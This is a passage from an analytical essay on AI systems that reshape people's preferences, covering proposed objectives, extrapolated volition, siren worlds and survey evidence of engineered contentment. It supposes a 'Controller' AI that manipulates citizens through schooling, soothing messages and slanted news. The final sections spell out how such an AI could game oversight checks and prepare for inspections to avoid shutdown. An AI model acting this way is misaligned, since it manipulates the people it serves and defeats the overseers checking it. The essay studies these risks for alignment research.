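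The developer estimates how pupils would have rated their lives if their tastes had developed without the AI's influence. If Ruth would otherwise have longed to travel, the AI gets no credit for making her content in the warehouse, so it has no incentive to do so. If the developer also marked moods as delicate, an AI whose goal was to make steel would no longer gain by cheering up its workers to prevent strikes.

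The method takes away the AI's reason to change people but doesn't stop it from changing them by accident. Suppose the Controller fills every school holiday with work experience because the factories need staff. Ruth may lose her taste for travel anyway, and the AI has no reason to avoid this. So the method works best where people's preferences are stable, meaning that they mostly stay the same unless something is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the simulated recommender system in Farquhar's own paper doesn't seem to meet this condition. The designers must also mark the right things. If they protect people's wants but forget their beliefs, the Controller can still gain by slanting the news.

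The constrained objective also rules out accidental changes. The AI can use only policies under which people's preferences would develop exactly as they would have without it, and it chooses the one with the highest real-time ratings. This protects both Bob and Derek, but Diana's trainer can't nudge her off the couch, since the nudge changes her state of mind, and a tutor can't teach algebra in a way that leads a pupil to enjoy it. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

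Another approach is to make the AI myopic, so that its objective counts only the reward for the present step, R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ). The AI would still have a reason to show clickbait.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. A video site might always pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, without planning ahead. But how long a session lasts depends on what the site recommends next, so each time it retrains on recent sessions, its predictions come to reflect the effects of its own later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining eventually produces the same behaviour as long-range planning. Real predictions are less accurate, and audiences keep changing, so nobody knows how far this happens in practice.

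### A veto for every version of the person

The last of the eight proposals doesn't choose among a person's different selves. Write EU(π; θ) for the total that version θ of a person would give to policy π over the whole run. The AI may follow π only if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(do nothing; θ) for every θ the person could come to have.

If several policies pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would all rather have a career than stay stuck, so the AI may push Taylor towards either career.

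Bob's case shows how the rule can forbid everything. Over ten steps, his original self gives 100 points to an AI that does nothing. Showing him conspiracy content even once replaces one step's 10 points with −100, bringing the total down to −10, so he vetoes it. His veto stands even though the conspiracy theorist he might become would gain a great deal. Doing nothing always passes, since it is the rule's baseline for comparison. So if any possible version of a person thinks doing nothing is the best the AI could do, the AI can do only what that version considers equally good. The tired Diana blocks every nudge in this way.

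The rule also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more capable, because every version of a person that the AI could bring about has a veto. If a Controller could raise a child to detest clinics, that hypothetical adult could veto clinics now. An AI that could instil almost any taste might therefore be allowed to do almost nothing.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob, before any conspiracy content | Derek | Diana, when tired |
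|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet | Nudges her |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
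| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | A version the designer trusts | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

No row automatically leads an AI to spare Bob and Derek but get Diana moving, because Bob's and Diana's numbers are identical. The privileged objective can treat them differently, but only because a person has decided whom to trust in each case.

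### What people would want if they knew more

A designer using the privileged objective picks one version of the person, θ*, and uses that version's ratings throughout. An obvious candidate is the person as they would be if well informed and given time to think things over.

Yudkowsky proposed something like this for the whole of humanity in a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, he wants box B. Yudkowsky's AI would likewise predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they diverged.

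An AI that serves what humanity would want if it were better informed gains nothing by soothing people, because its messages never reach that better-informed humanity. But its prediction depends on when it starts. If it started with Ruth's generation, it would be predicting what people who love warehouses would want if they knew more.

The prediction would also be hard to check, since nobody has ever been the ideal person whose wishes the AI is predicting. People's behaviour doesn't settle what they want either, because a man who buys a scratch card every Friday may enjoy gambling, or he may want to stop and lack the willpower. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even if we prefer simple explanations, so an AI also needs some assumption about how people go wrong.

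Even with a perfect prediction, someone must decide what counts as an improvement on the actual person. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch questioned the view that what is good for me is whatever I would want in ideal conditions, asking why those conditions matter. The natural answer is that a calm, informed person sees more clearly what is good, but this implies that something was already good before anyone wanted it, and that the ideal person is only a way of finding out what it was. Joe Carlsmith added in a 2021 essay on idealised values that different ways of improving a person may lead to different results. If Ruth read explorers' diaries for a year and then monks' diaries for a year, she might end up wanting something different than if she had read them in the opposite order, and "knowing more" gives no reason to prefer either order.

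Yudkowsky partly foresaw this and wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. The result then depends on their meta-preferences, which in Ruth's case may also come from the school. His defenders can reply that the method doesn't have to settle everything. If every reasonable way of informing people leads them to reject a life of lying on the ground in bliss, the AI can rule that life out without knowing which way is best. This seems right for extreme cases, but it helps less with a country that has clinics, concerts and a daily soothing message, because reasonable people already disagree about that.

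### Judging an AI by its role

People's preferences also shift when no AI is trying to change them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs each within about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session.

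On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. Models trained on one person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the least consistent group also got worse as time passed after training.

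Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an AI should follow their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should follow the later ones. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well. The participants were members of the public judging invented patients over a matter of days, so the study can't show how much moral views change over a lifetime. But it shows that even the "initial preferences" a developer would record depend partly on which day the developer asks.

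In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton doubt that preferences are the right target at all. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out the values that explain it, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They would instead hold each AI to standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A Controller's news service might then have to meet the standards of a good editor. An editor who hid the closure of Maria's car plant to keep readers cheerful would fail at her job, even if every reader later thanked her.

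Relying on role standards avoids choosing between Bob's two selves, but those standards have sometimes favoured managed contentment. In 1961 Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital and found that about 90% generally preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. Doctors changed their minds partly because they and their patients could argue about the practice. A Controller that ran the schools and the news could influence any such argument, so people would need to agree on its standards before it had that power and have a way to revise them afterwards.

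### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the claim that any AI people use a lot will change what they want. They would let the AI pursue its best estimate of people's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes them. They propose five:

- **Inner coherence:** the AI shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against one another for long.
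- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person should approve of how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect what they want shouldn't grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

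Epistemic integrity is the most useful of these against a Controller. It would rule out a news service that gave people a false picture of rents elsewhere, even if every item it reported was true. It might also require the Controller to tell Maria about the car plant, since her belief that the plant will stay open becomes more mistaken once the evidence points to closure.

Reflective endorsement is a much weaker test because, like the final objective, it leaves the decision to the person the AI has produced. Ruth would pass it, and probably the coherence test too.

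Bounded influence depends on the numbers that designers choose. In Kanwal and Tran's formula, the gap between a person's preferences and the baseline counts against a fixed budget at every step. If schooling permanently moved Ruth's preferences one unit from the baseline, it would use up a budget of 30 in 30 steps. So would a permanent love of music that she would otherwise never have had. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human teacher as the baseline for schools, but designers would then have to decide which teacher. They accept that these choices involve moral judgements, and that comparing people with how they would have been without the AI is a poor test for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

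Soothing messages may comply with all five limits. The praise that Maria's app gives her on survey day needn't change her values, narrow her options or give her a false belief about the world. It just improves her mood, which still raises the score if the AI's estimate of her well-being relies on her survey answers.

Kanwal and Tran call their limits meta-preferences, but designers would set them. An AI would find it harder to alter these limits by persuading users, though the limits may not match what a particular user wants. A developer could instead ask each person how they are willing to be changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can rate a change from one state of mind to another. Bob could then say in advance that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist.

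But an AI could probably engineer those wishes too. People already learn meta-preferences from one another. A novice in a monastery comes to want fewer desires, and many parents teach their children to want to be less greedy. In the extended model, a person's view of how they may be changed would be part of θ, which the AI's actions can alter. If the AI's score depended on the person's current view, the AI could raise its score by teaching them not to mind being changed and then changing them. If the score depended on the view they held at the start, they would be stuck with that view, as Bob was stuck with his cousin's theories.

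Meta-preferences may still be harder to change than ordinary wants. The woman who stimulated her own brain all day kept begging her family to take the device away, so her craving hadn't changed her view of it. But she is only one patient, and nobody was trying to change that view. Before the AI has had much influence on adults, a developer could record how they are willing to be changed, then require a long delay and outside advice before accepting any revision to that record. A five-year-old starting at the Controller's school has no earlier view to record, so other people have to set the limits for her.

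## What near-universal contentment would show

The people who set those limits would also have to check that the Controller was keeping to them, and an obvious way is to ask citizens how they feel. Suppose 99% say they are content with their lives. If the Controller can raise the answers directly, through messages or schooling, this would be poor evidence about how people live, though it would be wonderful news from an ordinary country. An answer is evidence about someone's life only if a worse life would have led to a different answer, and this Controller could get 99% whether or not it had built any clinics.

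Near-universal contentment might still be good evidence about the Controller. If managed populations report it more often than free ones do, such a report is evidence that the population is managed. The less often free populations would report the same thing, the stronger that evidence is.

### Counting countries

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 countries each have their own Controller. The Controller manages people's psychology in 100 of them and leaves their minds alone in the other 900. Management usually works, so 90 of the 100 managed countries report 99% contentment, compared with 45 (5%) of the unmanaged ones. An inspector who knows only that a country reports 99% contentment must be in one of these 135. Since 90 of them are managed, the chance that the country is managed has risen from 10% to about 67%.

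Now suppose that 60% of thriving, unmanaged societies report 99% contentment. Then 540 unmanaged countries report it, alongside the same 90 managed ones, and the chance that a country reporting it is managed is only about 14%.

The calculation is Bayes' rule. If M stands for management and C for the report of 99% contentment,

P(M | C) = P(C | M) × P(M) / [P(C | M) × P(M) + P(C | not M) × P(not M)].

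Raising P(C | not M) alone from 5% to 60% turned a serious warning into a faint one. At 90% the report would be no warning, and above that it would be mildly reassuring. The results also depend on the starting figure, and would be about 95% and 60% if half of all Controllers managed people. A hedonist would add that 67% is only the chance that people are being managed, which need not be wrong.

### How content free countries are

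In spring 2026, 98% of people in Denmark said they were very or fairly satisfied with their lives, according to the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026). The figure was 96% in Ireland, the Netherlands and Slovenia, and 87% across the EU. Denmark's result is one point below the 99% in the example, and nobody suspects that an AI is keeping Danes content. For this question, 60% looks like a better guess than 5%.

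But the question offers only four answers, and "satisfied" combines the top two. Just 23% of people in the EU, and 67% in Denmark, said they were *very* satisfied. Scales from 0 to 10 distinguish more finely between satisfied people. Finland came first in the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* with an average of 7.764, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put average life satisfaction in the EU at 7.3 in 2023. If the Controller's citizens averaged 9.9, they would be far above both, and even 5% might be too high a guess for a free country. So anyone who treats 99% contentment as a warning has to say what question people were answering.

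Today's surveys can't settle whether near-universal contentment would be a sign of psychological management, because no free country has yet had a superintelligence working for it. If an AI had cured dementia and made housing cheap, people might be much happier than Danes are now, even if it didn't manage their psychology. But they might also get used to these improvements and go back to rating their lives 8 out of 10.

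People's answers to other questions can help show whether their contentment is being managed, because contented people in free countries often complain about things other than their own lives. In Finland 95% were satisfied with their lives, yet 77% called the economy bad. In France 87% were satisfied, but 67% thought the country in general was in a bad way. Denmark is an exception, with 92% saying their economy was doing well. Still, there would be more reason for suspicion if people were delighted with the economy, the trains and the Controller as well as their own lives. A Controller that knew this might deliberately leave people some things to complain about.

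### Choosing the world that looks best

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) explains why an inspector who examines a whole society instead of one survey might still be fooled. Armstrong imagines an evil AI that people have confined so well that it can only design future worlds and show them to us. If we approve of one, it comes about exactly as shown. The AI would design what he calls a siren world, which seems irresistibly attractive but contains terrible suffering. A whole future is too large for anyone to inspect completely, so the AI can put the suffering where we won't look.

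The evil AI is only there to show that such worlds are possible. If they are, a neutral search through every possible future for the one that most impresses us could also find them. It could also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which needn't hide anything evil but where everything serves to impress the inspector. He compares two superintelligences, one looking after independently happy people and the other running human-like puppets that can display any feeling. If an outsider rates both populations on a scale that both AIs know, the puppets will probably score higher, because happy people don't devote all their time to showing that they are happy.

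Armstrong's remedy is to choose at random among worlds that seem good enough, rather than search for the best one. A commenter suggested taking the first world that passes. Armstrong expected acceptable worlds to be far more common than deceptive ones.

Another commenter objected that this doesn't show why the breadth of the search matters. If a narrow search and a broad one draw from the same mixture of worlds, the proportion of deceptive ones should on average be the same. Armstrong answered that a search goes wrong if it includes even one deceptive world, because that world will rank highest. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive. A random search of 10¹⁰² worlds would include about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly no deceptive one. A search of 10¹²² would include about 100 deceptive ones, and one of those would rank highest.

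The commenter accepted that this made the argument clearer but objected that our test of a good world is our best estimate of what is good. The world that scores highest on it may not be the best one, but the commenter saw no reason why it should be worse than a world picked at random from those that pass. Armstrong replied that effort spent on making a world look good is taken away from making it good. For example, if we want apples but count bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

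This reply works only where contentment and health compete. Clinics make people healthier and also raise their survey answers, so up to a point, pursuing contentment also improves health. But where soothing messages are cheaper than clinics, a Controller maximising the score would start with the messages, and Armstrong's worry seems justified. His remedy of telling the Controller to stop at an average of 8 helps less, because it might still choose the cheapest way to reach that score rather than a random one. Another commenter pointed out that deceptive worlds may not be rare if people build AIs whose values are slightly wrong.

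### Pretending to be content

People may also say they are content because it is safer. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that some revolutions surprise everyone because people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak. He called this concealment preference falsification and later wrote a book about it, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

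In a small version of his argument, ten colleagues all dislike their boss. One will complain whatever the others do. Two would join if two people were already complaining, and six more would join at three, four, five, six, seven and eight respectively. The last would join only if ten were already complaining, so she never will. With one person complaining, nobody else joins, and the office looks loyal. Then one of the two who were waiting for two complainers has a bad morning and decides that one is enough. That makes two, which brings in the third, who brings in the fourth, and by the afternoon nine people are complaining, though hardly anyone's opinion of the boss has changed.

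The classic case is East Germany's local elections of 7 May 1989, in which voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates. The official result was 98.85% in favour. Civil rights activists who watched the count at many polling stations found that an average of 7% had voted against, and between 10% and 20% at some stations, according to *Die Kommunalwahlen in der DDR vom 7. Mai 1989* (2014), a briefing by the German parliament's research service. Officials destroyed the ballot papers a week after announcing the result, so nobody can establish the true figure.

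The officials had therefore faked part of the result, but even by the activists' count, about 93% had voted in favour. Many voters didn't know how to vote no, and those who went into the booth stood out. The Berlin Wall fell six months later. The Helsinki Commission's *Elections in the German Democratic Republic* (1990) records that at the first free election, in March 1990, an alliance led by the Christian Democrats won almost 50% by promising rapid unification. The renamed ruling party got about 16%. Comparing the two elections somewhat exaggerates how much people had been hiding, because the Christian Democrats had also been on the single list, and many voters must have changed their minds in the ten months between the elections.

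An honest count would have exposed the fraud, and a ballot that people trusted to be secret would have exposed much of the hidden discontent. Neither would expose engineered contentment, because it works through what Lukes calls the third dimension of power, which shapes people's desires so that they have no grievance to hide. Ruth really loves warehouse routine, so she would give the same answer in a secret ballot as she gives to her supervisor.

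Engineered contentment might also last longer than feigned contentment. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so is a burden. Someone who has hidden her views for years may be glad of a chance to stop. Ruth isn't hiding hers, so a crowd protesting in the square gives her no reason to join it. If a population under a Controller never rose up as East Germans did in 1989, that could mean that its people were free and happy, or that the Controller had controlled them more thoroughly than the East German government controlled its citizens.

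### Ways to check, and ways to cheat

Letting people complain and leave safely is the best check for hidden discontent. Kern and Hainmueller used applications for exit visas in East Germany to measure dissatisfaction without relying on what people told interviewers, and the regional pattern supported their survey results. If a Controller opened the borders and hardly anyone left, we could largely rule out that the population was secretly desperate to go. But the Controller could safely open them after teaching children to dislike travel. It could also let the few malcontents leave, which would have the same effect as exile to Huxley's islands. Status quo bias would also keep some people at home, even if nobody had managed their psychology.

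A second check is to give people news from a source the Controller doesn't run. If their contentment depends on not knowing certain facts, it should fall once they learn them. Making the news available isn't enough, because students in Beijing mostly ignored foreign news until someone paid them to read it. Inspectors would have to choose citizens at random, pay them to follow an outside source for some months and compare them with citizens who hadn't followed it. Even then, a fall in contentment might only mean that the news was bad that year, and no change might mean that people had watched the films and skipped the politics, as many East Germans seem to have done with West German television. The Controller could defeat this check by feeding stories to the outside source, or by teaching people from childhood that foreigners lie.

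Inspectors could also tell people how their contentment came about and see whether it lasts. This would catch what Colburn calls covert influence, such as the survey-day praise from Maria's app. Such news can upset people for a while without changing their minds, so the inspectors should ask again a year later. They should also tell people in an ordinary town how advertisers and parents shaped their tastes, to see how much this kind of news lowers anyone's contentment. A Controller could prepare for the check by using methods that still work after people learn about them, as early schooling may, or by teaching citizens that everyone's happiness has causes and that it is unreasonable to mind.

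Comparing managed people with similar people whom no Controller has influenced should reveal the most, because it can show what Ruth might have wanted with a different education. Kern and Hainmueller could make a similar comparison because hills and distance, rather than people's own opinions, largely decided who could watch West German television. Their surveys came from an official youth institute, which handed out unmarked forms to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn. Some of the 3,564 respondents may still have hidden their views. If people with and without Western television hid them equally, the difference between the two groups would still be accurate, even if the results for each group were wrong.

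The same method could show how much contentment a Controller adds, but not whether the added contentment is good. Inspectors would therefore also have to compare the managed and unmanaged groups in other ways, such as what they know, how healthy they are and how varied their plans are. The Controller could distort the comparison by making life worse for the unmanaged group, or by influencing its members through friends and relatives. If the Controller was going to govern everyone, people would have to set aside an unmanaged group beforehand.

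Rewarding the Controller for passing all four checks would make them part of what it optimises. Armstrong makes this point about adding filters to a search. If a world must satisfy a summary, an automated check and a human inspector, the search will find worlds that satisfy all three. Surprise checks whose results never affect the Controller's score would be harder to prepare for, but a Controller that expects people to switch it off if it fails still has a reason to prepare.

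We can use invented pass rates to illustrate how useful a check would be in the 135 countries with 99% contentment, of which 90 are managed. Suppose an unmanaged country passes 95% of the time. If managed countries pass only 30% of the time, because their Controllers are clumsy, a pass lowers the chance that a country is managed from 67% to about 39%. If capable Controllers get their countries through 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 65%, so passing is very weak evidence against management. A failure would still raise the chance to 80%, because managed countries would fail twice as often as unmanaged ones.
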